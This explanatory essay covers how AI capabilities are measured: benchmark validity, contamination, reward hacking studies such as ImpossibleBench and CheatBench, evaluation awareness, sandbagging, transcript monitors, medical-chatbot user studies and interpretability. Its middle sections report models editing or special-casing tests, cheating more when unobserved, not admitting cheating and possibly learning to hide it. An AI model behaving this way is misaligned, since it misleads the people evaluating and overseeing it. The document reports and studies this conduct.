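Suppose next year's expense claims are just like last year's, and the agent keeps deciding them correctly. If the company then lets it negotiate with suppliers because it has shown "financial judgement", the company is relying on the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. A test can predict success with expense claims very well and still measure financial judgement poorly.

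To illustrate the problem, Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To test him, an examiner has to choose some vases and decide what counts as a right answer. If the examiner uses only Yuan dynasty vases, Kevin's success is evidence of his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar.

A valid test should have tasks that look like a sensible way to test the ability. Its scores should agree with those from other tests of the same ability (*convergent validity*). If two tests of "reasoning" rank the same models very differently, at least one of them is mislabeled. Its scores also shouldn't match those from tests of other abilities too closely (*discriminant* or *divergent validity*). If a reasoning test ranks models exactly as a vocabulary test does, it may be measuring vocabulary. *What AI Benchmarks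 Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the convergent and discriminant checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

The second check is hard to apply to AI models. Newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so their scores on two unrelated tests may rise together. Comparing models of similar size and age would help, but there may be too few of them for a clear answer.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviews 445 articles about language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how researchers deal with construct validity, which is how well a benchmark's tasks reflect the ability they are meant to measure. It warns that weak construct validity can lead to unsupported scientific claims and misguided policy, and it gives researchers a checklist for designing new benchmarks.

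A metric's name can mislead even when its definition is clear. METR defines an AI agent's "time horizon" by how long tasks take a person, although the name suggests how long the agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR also describes human time as a very imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for a model.

#### When does a model have a capability?

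Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed "if it 'tried'". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they assume today's models aren't agents. The condition allows for obstacles like the broken arm in Malik's example, and "reliably" rules out lucky successes. If a model answers a sum in words and the marking program accepts only digits, the failure doesn't show that the model can't add.

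The meaning of "the model" also matters. Harding and Sharadin mean the trained network alone. They treat the instructions, the way of choosing each word and any filters as background conditions, which an examiner can vary. METR, for instance, first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose suitable software for running it, then measures its performance on a separate set.

This is a good way to find out what a network could do, which is what someone worried about dangerous capabilities needs to know. The company with the expense claims needs to know how the network will perform with the particular instructions, tools and filters the company will use, because if these make it fail, the claims will still be wrong. So the company should test the whole system as its staff will use it, and test it again whenever any part changes. A failure in that setup shows that the system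 isn't yet competent at the job, though the network may have the capability.

#### Predicting success from a profile of abilities

A single score also doesn't show which new cases a model will get right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to predict this by rating what each question requires. Its rubrics cover 18 kinds of demand, including knowledge and cognitive skills, each rated from 0 (negligible) to 5 or more.

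The resulting collection is called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and therefore 289,944 ratings.

Suppose a model answers most questions that need knowledge up to level 3 but few that need more, and can handle reasoning up to level 4. If a new question needs level 2 knowledge and level 3 reasoning, the model will probably succeed. If it needs level 5 knowledge, the model will probably fail, however easy the reasoning is. A program called an *assessor* learns such patterns from past results and predicts success on questions the model hasn't tried. It also accounts for how easy the answer is to guess. The 2025 paper reports high predictive power, including on tasks and benchmarks new to the assessor.

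Such a prediction has to beat a simple guess to be useful. If a model gets 85 percent of questions right, a program that always predicts success will be right 85 percent of the time, but it can't help anyone decide which questions to send to a person.

An examiner can also use the ratings to check construct validity. If a benchmark is supposed to measure reasoning but its questions differ mainly in how much obscure knowledge they need, the ratings will show this. The examiner can then remove the questions that need such knowledge or rename the benchmark.

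ADeLe's ratings are based on the text of each question, so they can include only the demands visible there. In FrontierCode's `LOG_WARNING()` task, a rater could see from the request how much C++ knowledge the task required, but not the unstated requirement that Claude Opus 4.8 missed.

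## AI systems that learn or recognise their tests

Suppose the supplier of the expense-claims agent gets the company's 300 test claims and trains the agent on them. The agent then decides all 300 correctly. The claims are still typical and the answer key is still right, but the result no longer shows that the agent fails on less than 1 percent of claims, because it may do worse on claims it wasn't trained on.

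A system can also do better on a test than at the work because its developers chose or trained it for a high score, or because it finds a way to score well without doing the work. If it recognises that it is being tested, it may behave differently than it does in use.

### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on much of the public web, so the training data may include a published test and its answers. Researchers call this *contamination*. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench, for example, found models that could recall some of the fixes word for word. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to two students who both score 92 percent on an exam, so that nobody can tell from the scores which of them had seen the answer key.

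The obvious precaution is to keep the test private, but Angulo and colleagues argue that this closes only one of five routes:

| What reaches the model | Example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself, in any wording | A published exam question, or a paraphrase of it | Keep the test private |
| The source behind the question | The published case report on which someone based a private medical question | Ask questions that combine several sources |
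| The outcome the question asks about | A "prediction" of a discovery made before training ended | Ask about events that are still unresolved |
| The pattern of the question | A new word problem built like thousands of old ones | Change the names and numbers, and see whether the score holds |
| The answer, during the test | A bug fix left in the project's history | Isolate the system and read the record of what it did |

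Developers often look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words that match test items, but this search can miss paraphrases. In a 2023 experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite, researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items, and its score rose to the level of GPT-4, a far stronger model. A search for matching words would have missed the reworded items.

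Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, but they can test whether it has memorised a benchmark's questions. One method is to hide an answer option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. A model that reproduces the exact text of an arbitrary wrong option, such as an incorrect date, has probably seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed hidden options correctly much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the question.

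*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) applies another method of detecting contamination. It checks whether scores on a benchmark rise more after its release than scores on other benchmarks would predict. Scores could also rise this way because developers trained their models on the same type of task without ever using the test items. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares several such methods and concludes that none covers every type of contamination.

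### Optimising towards the measure

A score can mislead even if the system has never seen a test item. According to Goodhart's law, as it is usually stated, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Choosing the highest scorer is enough to cause the problem. Suppose the company tries 20 versions of its agent on 100 claims, and every version would get 80 percent of all claims right in the long run. Chance spreads the scores with a standard deviation of

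$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 percentage points. If the versions' luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87 or 88 percent on average. The company picks that version, and on the next 100 claims it will probably get about 80 right.

More generally, suppose a score is the sum of competence $C$ and an unrelated error $E$, and both follow bell curves. A system that scores $d$ points above average is then, on average, better than its rivals by only

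$$d \times \frac{\text{Var}(C)}{\text{Var}(C) + \text{Var}(E)}.$$

If half the variation in scores comes from error, a 10-point lead reflects a real difference of about 5 points. "Error" here includes anything that raises the score without improving the work, such as a layout that graders like.

Training can do more damage than selection because it changes the system in whatever direction raises the score. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2022 study of four domains in which stronger optimisation could raise the measured reward while performance on the intended goal fell. In a 2023 study, researchers optimised a model against a *reward model*, a program that predicts what people will prefer. When they optimised too far, a stronger reward model rated the results lower. *CheatBench* also mentions that Anthropic rolled back a training run in 2026 after agents had learned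 to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

Developers can detect the problem by keeping a second measure out of training, such as expert verdicts on a sample of the work, and checking whether it still rises with the first. If they then use the second measure to choose between versions, it also becomes a target and they need a third.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that the test's makers did not intend and would not accept. In 2026 it became common enough to spoil a major measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June and detected more cheating than with any other public model in the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task rules out.

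The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | When this would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done these tasks honestly |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well on these tasks as on others of the same length |
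| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | The model could have done all these tasks honestly |

A model's measured success rate can depend on how the examiner scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It cheats on four, and of the other six it completes three and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the examiner leaves out the four tasks, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success.

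METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do and gives a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. It would also bias the result if models cheat more on tasks they find hard. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight coding models on twenty tasks and found that more of the models tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of their ability. All three figures also depend on METR having noticed the cheating.

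METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

An employer who would reject work done by cheating can reasonably count runs in which the model cheated as failures, but this isn't a sound way to measure what the model is capable of, because the true figure could be much higher.

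### Tests that no honest solution can pass

METR had to decide case by case what was cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided most of this difficulty by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the task. If the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, a changed test might require it to classify 7 as not prime. They instructed the agent to stop and report the problem if a test was flawed. An agent that passes must therefore have taken a shortcut, such as editing the test or treating 7 as a special case.

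In October 2025, GPT-5 cheated to pass 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54 percent of those with two contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, it did so on only 2.9 percent of the tasks with one wrong value. Stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These figures are less exact than the design suggests. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark, which had 348 SWE-bench tasks of each type, and dropped 54 of one type and 66 of the other because the changes had broken the test files.

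Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, applied the same idea to newer models with 20 small tasks of their own. In one, the function must recognise palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but a test requires it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each model made 120 attempts:

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Of these, clearly explained to the user |
|---|---|---|
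| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

Ozer and Nti have released the study's transcripts and its code, which Claude helped to write. They had earlier asked the models whether they would take shortcuts at work, and GPT-5.6 Sol never chose one in 200 dilemmas. A model's answers about cheating are therefore poor evidence of how it will behave.

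The instructions said to follow the specification, but they also said the task was accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. So the models had probably been interpreting unclear instructions differently. When Kimi K3 did cheat, it usually told the user, which is much less harmful than hiding it.

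Clear instructions have not been shown to solve the problem. In 2025, strict wording had already cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent on LiveCodeBench's contradictory tasks, but only from 66 to 54 percent on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Ozer and Nti's tasks are small, so their result doesn't show how the newer models would behave in a whole repository.

Phan and colleagues object to obviously impossible tests because an agent may think they are broken and try to repair them. CheatBench instead uses tasks that seem possible but offer a way to cheat. For example, an agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, and a clue in the files leads to the coordinates. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but trying to read the coordinates does.

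Average cheating rates over ten categories ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47 percent. Opus 5.5 still cheated in 62 percent of the mathematics runs. Muse Spark 1.3's rate rose from 42 to 97 percent when the researchers replaced Meta's own agent software with a general-purpose program, so these rates describe a model in a particular setup. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

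A low cheating rate can reflect a lack of effort. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. A Kimi model cheated in 21 percent of all runs, but in 47 percent of the runs where it had recorded at least one experiment.

### Recognising an evaluation

*Evaluation awareness* is the ability to tell a test from real use. A system with this ability could follow the rules when it recognises a test and ignore them in real use.

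In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 evaluation sessions and 333 sessions of real use, and asked them to identify which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUC, the measure Spangher and colleagues used for their predictors. Guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three big companies in the study scored higher than its predecessors.

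Whether a model identifies a test depends on the question it is asked. GPT-5.4 almost never called SWE-bench or GDPval tasks evaluations when asked about the motive for the request, but usually did when asked where the session came from. Both answers are reasonable, since people built these tests from real work. The models may also have relied on style, because every model in one comparison rated real sessions written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by other models. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

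Awareness of a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In CheatBench, agents that voiced suspicion of an honesty test cheated as often as the rest. When Ozer and Nti told some agents that a human auditor would review every change, Kimi K3's cheating rate fell from 95 to 43 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 97 to 75 percent, but the rates of the other three models that cheated barely changed. An examiner can measure such effects by giving a system matched tasks, with and without signs of a test or an observer, and comparing its behaviour.

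A system might also deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Its score would then understate its competence, a serious problem if the test is for dangerous abilities. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (CMS, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that models can sometimes do this when someone prompts them to. The finding doesn't show that they do it routinely. A model may be sandbagging if it fails a test question but uses the same knowledge correctly in ordinary work.

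### What the remedies cost

Private tests lose their protection over time. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a dataset whose maker had kept the questions and answers off the public web, but notes that a new benchmark may be partly contaminated within months of its creation. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that even restricted benchmarks can leak indirectly, for example when developers train one model on another's output. New tasks avoid this, but someone has to keep writing them. Scores may also rise only because the latest batch is easier, so examiners need to repeat some tasks across batches.

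Hiding the tests from AI agents works well against reward hacking. When Zhong and colleagues did this, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks because they couldn't use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored honest performance, but it stopped only cheating that involved editing the tests. A sensible compromise is to give agents some tests to work with and grade them on others they can't see.

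Examiners can also read transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did, but this takes a lot of time, so they often use a model to do it. Zhong and colleagues' model monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks. *Hodoscope* (2026) instead automatically compares two groups of transcripts and picks out actions that are unusually common in one. It found the same cheating patterns in ImpossibleBench that people had found by reading, though it needed runs on the unaltered tasks for comparison.

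A model's own account of whether it cheated is weak evidence. AISI found cheating in all its capability evaluations, and *Frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) quotes its finding that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their reasoning. Goodhart's law applies here too, because a model trained to stop producing suspicious reasoning may learn to cheat without writing it down. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the model's reasoning, but warned that if a future model misbehaves less visibly, outsiders without deep access to the company's internal systems won't be able to tell whether it has improved or has learned to avoid detection.

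Comparing test results with real use addresses evaluation awareness most directly. Li and colleagues describe a method in which researchers take a real conversation, remove the last answer and have a new model write a replacement. The test then closely resembles real use, although traces of the original model's style remain in the earlier answers. The method requires access to users' conversations, which raises privacy problems, and real requests don't come with correct answers to grade against.

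Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes, as with FrontierCode's private rubrics. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro, and Sosso and colleagues could audit CLEVER, because those benchmarks were public.

Publishing a specification interferes less with verification than publishing a test does. If a company publishes its rules for expense claims and a supplier trains an agent to follow them, the company gets what it wanted, apart from anything the rules leave out. But if the supplier trains the agent on the particular claims in the test, or on the program that marks them, the agent may pass without being able to handle other claims. The company could therefore publish the rules, the method for choosing claims and last year's test, while keeping this year's claims secret. Driving examiners similarly test learners on public traffic law along a route the learners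 don't know in advance.

Even then, readers need to know what precautions the examiner took for a particular score. Angulo and colleagues propose a short disclosure form for this, in which "unknown" is a valid answer. None of the 41 documents they examined addressed all five routes of contamination. The people who coded the documents often disagreed about which items applied, so the detailed percentages are rough.

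## Where the comparison with human tacit skill breaks down

Learner drivers in Britain get a licence by passing a theory test and then driving for about 40 minutes with an examiner beside them. The examiner watches them merge into traffic a few times, and nobody asks them to explain how they do it. The licence then covers motorways, snow and night driving for decades.

Examiners have long certified skills that nobody could fully describe. In *Abilities and skills*, Ackerman describes the "trade tests" of the First World War, which identified people who were already competent mechanics, cooks or barbers. The most successful tests made people do the work. Medical students rotate through a series of short stations, each typically with an actor playing a patient and an examiner watching. In *Knowing your robot*, Héder (2026) retells Polanyi's memory of a radiology class whose professor couldn't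 say what to look for in a lung X-ray. The students learned it anyway, and proved it by reading new X-rays for which the right answers were already known. Ackerman thinks nobody can yet measure differences in tacit knowledge itself, but these exams only need to measure work that depends on it.

The exams are very short compared with the competence they certify. They work because examiners can assume a good deal about any human candidate:

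- The abilities that the exam tests usually go together with others that it doesn't.
- The candidate grew up among people and learned what nearly everyone learns.
- The person who passes today will be much the same next month.
- In many professions, the candidate has already spent years working under supervision.
- The candidate will answer for mistakes, and so has a reason to avoid work that is too difficult.

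An AI system can pass the same exam when none of these is true of it.

### Abilities that go together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but Hernández-Orallo warns in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that this is a fact about the human population. Two abilities may depend on quite different mechanisms and still look like one, because people who have the first usually have the second. Machines needn't follow this pattern. Computers beat the best people at chess in the late 1990s but took about 20 more years to beat them at Go, using a completely different approach.

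Hernández-Orallo wrote before today's language models, which are far more general than the systems he had in mind. But their abilities can still be uneven in ways that would be odd in a person. *PSEBench* (2026) tests how models handle reports of patient-safety events in hospitals. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B came fairly close to mid-range commercial models at reaching the right verdict, but scores for noticing that a report lacked necessary information fell as low as 36.5 percent in this group. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro led on verdicts but were also inconsistent when they had to interact. Three models with special medical training came last, whereas we would expect doctors to do better at this than other hospital staff. These three models are also smaller than the leaders, which may explain part of the result.

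Human abilities aren't perfectly unified either. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein and his colleagues found that a doctor's success on one case was a poor guide to success on another, which is one reason for clinical exams to use many stations. Even for people, examiners had to learn by experiment how well success on one task predicts success on another, and we can't assume their findings apply to a language model.

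### A shared upbringing

A driving examiner doesn't check whether the candidate realises that a child may run after a ball. Ackerman points out that human workers bring many nearly universal skills to even the simplest job, and that no suitable list of these skills exists. An AI system learns differently from a human, so an examiner can't assume it has these skills, and can't add them all to the exam without a list.

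Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan gave a precise version of this problem in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Let $f^*$ be the correct understanding of a concept, and let $H$ be all the ways in which people understand or misunderstand it. A short set of questions $S$ is a good exam for people if

$$f \in H \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \text{ in } S \quad \text{together imply} \quad f = f^*.$$

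In other words, every human misunderstanding produces at least one wrong answer in $S$. Teachers can write such exams because they know the usual mistakes. But a model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, so its $f$ lies outside $H$. It can then answer every question in $S$ correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. The paper calls this a *potemkin*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

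"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" looked for cases in which a model could explain a concept but not apply it. It tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. But when a model that had given a correct definition had to say whether something was an example of the concept, it still made 55 percent as many errors as it would have by guessing. Models also often failed to write or edit an example correctly.

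The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models' rates can't be inferred from these. People also sometimes state a concept correctly and misapply it, as Ryle's chess player does with his maxims. Models differ from people in degree here, and the argument about $H$ holds whatever the rates are. An exam for a model has to test use as well as definitions, including uses that would not be worth testing in a person.

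### Stability, supervision and accountability

A driver's skill doesn't change when the examiner rephrases an instruction, but a model's accuracy can depend on how a prompt is presented. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2024 study in which changing only the format of a prompt moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The effect seems smaller in newer models but hasn't gone away. The supplier may also replace the model behind a service with one that hasn't been given the same tests. But an unchanged model doesn't get tired, forget its training or pick up bad habits over time, so it can be more stable than a person if the company using it controls the version.

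An employer can give an AI system a period of supervised practice. The company with the expense-claims agent, for example, could have accountants check every decision for six months. But while a trainee doctor keeps what they learned under supervision, the company may have to repeat the checks when it moves to the next model.

Accountability is the hardest to reproduce. A driver who has never driven on ice can stay home, and the risk of injury or a criminal conviction gives them a reason to. Licensing relies on this caution because the exam can't cover every condition. A company can be liable for what its AI system does, but that doesn't give the system a similar reason to be careful. Even the prospect of an auditor's review barely affected three of the five models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment.

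Staying within one's competence also requires knowing its limits. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of language models' confidence in which the models' 99 percent confidence ranges contained the true answer only about 65 percent of the time. People are overconfident too, but licensing bodies have learned from a century of experience how overconfident new drivers are.

### From medical exams to patients

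The best evidence that exam success may not carry over comes from medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name possible causes and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

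The models did very well when the researchers gave them the whole description, but much of that success disappeared on the way to the participant's answer:

| Stage | How often it included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model answers alone, from the full description | 94.9% |
| Model mentions a condition while talking to a participant | 66 to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant names a condition afterwards | Under 34.5% |

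The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with chatbots. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3 percent of the time. People with chatbots were right no more than 44.2 percent of the time, and the control group did about the same.

The first drop in the table occurred partly because people left out necessary information, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. In an exam question, the relevant facts have already been selected. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's complaint and a well-formed question the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis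 in 66 cases. A large part of diagnosis can therefore depend on history-taking, which written exam questions leave out.

The second drop occurred because participants couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7 percent were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of the same type of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

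Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

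The study is limited because its participants were imagining their symptoms, and real pain might make someone describe them more fully, or less. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so they had few chances to be right. The models are from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it isn't clear whether better models would do better with users.

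#### Later studies

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) addressed the first drop. The researchers, mostly at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and all four were more accurate. Their lists included the right diagnosis about three-quarters of the time. Accuracy was similar whether the chatbot followed the questions that medical students learn or chose its own.

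Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, but they couldn't question the patients. The diagnoses counted as correct were also just what users said a doctor had told them. More importantly, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user decided to do, so the study doesn't address the second drop.

Users who know the subject can do much better at this second step. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, saw the answers and sources from a system called CORA, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 of their 521 right ones, and a test of CORA alone could not have predicted either number.

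Tests of newer models without human users have had mixed results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The system recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. For example, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours for a dangerous complication of diabetes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test's format caused some of the errors. In its comparison, five models were right 63.6 percent of the time in an exam-style format and 70.1 percent when the questions read like messages from patients, so an exam can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large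 language models*, GPT-5.5 was the best of three models on questions about breathing problems, but all three made major safety errors.

None of these three studies shows whether members of the public would now get more from a chatbot than from a search engine. In the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the 2026 study, one of the researchers compares testing with real users to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass. A drug company has to run those trials even if the chemistry looks good, and the table suggests that developers should likewise test with real users even if a chatbot gets high exam scores.

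### Resetting and copying the candidate

In other respects, an AI system is much easier to test than a person. An examiner can restart a model before each test so that it has no memory of earlier ones, whereas a doctor who met the same actor playing a patient twice in one exam would remember the first meeting.

The ChatGPT Health study ran each of 60 cases in 16 versions, varying such things as the patient's race and sex and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, playing down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7, usually towards less urgent care. The true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 37, but the effect is clear. A doctor shown all 16 versions would realise what was being tested, so researchers who study such biases in doctors usually have to compare different doctors, who vary for many other reasons.

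Repeating a test can also locate a weakness precisely. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) asked GPT-5 the same eight questions about a research paper 30 times each. The answers were consistent in 222 of 240 cases. All 18 deviations came from two questions, on which the model was consistent only 70 percent of the time. An employer could have a person check those two kinds of question and let the model answer the other six, though its consistent answers could still be wrong.

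Examiners can also keep fuller records for a model than for a person. Ackerman mentions that American airline pilots must requalify regularly, and that under union agreements everything except the pass or fail result is then deleted. No union agreement restricts keeping a model's detailed results, although its supplier may object.

Human drivers have to be tested individually, but one test can cover every identical copy of a model. Examiners can therefore make that test much longer than would be practical for a person. However, every copy will share any fault the test misses, whereas human drivers have different blind spots and so don't all misjudge the same junction. For the same reason, a second opinion from another copy is much less useful than one from a second doctor.

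### Skill that passes by copying a file

In the early 1970s, Collins studied British groups that were trying to build a TEA laser, which a Canadian laboratory had recently announced. He reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that no group he studied had succeeded using only written information. The successful groups had all been in personal contact with somebody who had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved between laboratories. Even then, they couldn't tell whether they had learned enough until their own laser worked.

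Collins later explained that builders needed, among other things, a short lead between two of the components. At first nobody knew that the lead's length mattered, so the written accounts didn't mention it. Builders who copied the layout of a working laser got a short lead by accident, while others who arranged the parts more sensibly could end up with a longer one and a laser that failed.

A trained model's skill transfers differently. It is stored in the *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the network's connections. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion of them, which fit in a file of about 16 gigabytes. Anyone who copies the file and runs it correctly gets the whole skill, including the equivalent of every short lead that nobody has noticed, without needing to meet the people who trained the model.

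The weights fully record the skill, but they can't serve as a specification, because nobody can read them and see what the model does when a contributor's patch ignores the house style. Collins's 2010 book distinguishes two ways people can make a skill explicit. *Mechanisation* means building a machine that does the job, and *explanation* means giving a scientific account of how the job gets done. The weights provide mechanisation without explanation. That may satisfy a buyer who only wants the work done, but an examiner who wants to know where the skill will fail would also want the explanation.

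### Knowing more than it can tell

A model's answer can be unreliable when it is asked how it does something. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic showed why in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), where they traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59.

The network used two main routes at once. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out only its last digit, using something like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. If the first route puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer is 95, because that is the only number in the range ending in 5.

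When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had used the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. According to Anthropic, the model learned to do sums directly during training, because doing so helped it predict text, but learned to explain sums from explanations people had written.

Claude therefore fits Polanyi's phrase about knowing more than one can tell. But while Polanyi's cyclist admits that he can't say how he keeps his balance, Claude confidently described a correct method of addition that it hadn't used.

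People also give explanations that leave out what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. A candidate's explanation is therefore imperfect evidence in any oral exam. But a pupil who recites the schoolbook method has usually learned to add that way, so a teacher can reasonably infer that the pupil will cope with longer sums. We can't assume the same link between the method Claude recites and the way it adds, so its explanation doesn't support that inference.

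Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input and can affect the answer, so it is better evidence of the model's process than an explanation given afterwards. But Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which the written reasoning didn't reflect how the model had reached its decision.

### What looking inside can add

*Interpretability* is the study of a network's internal workings. Researchers look for *features*, patterns of activity that seem to have a meaning, such as "a number ending in 6". They then suppress or alter these features and check whether the output changes as expected. A driving examiner cannot test a candidate this way. Héder notes that people can take an AI system apart, put it back together and slow it down for study, and he thinks it is a mistake to judge one by its behaviour alone when its internal workings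 can be examined.

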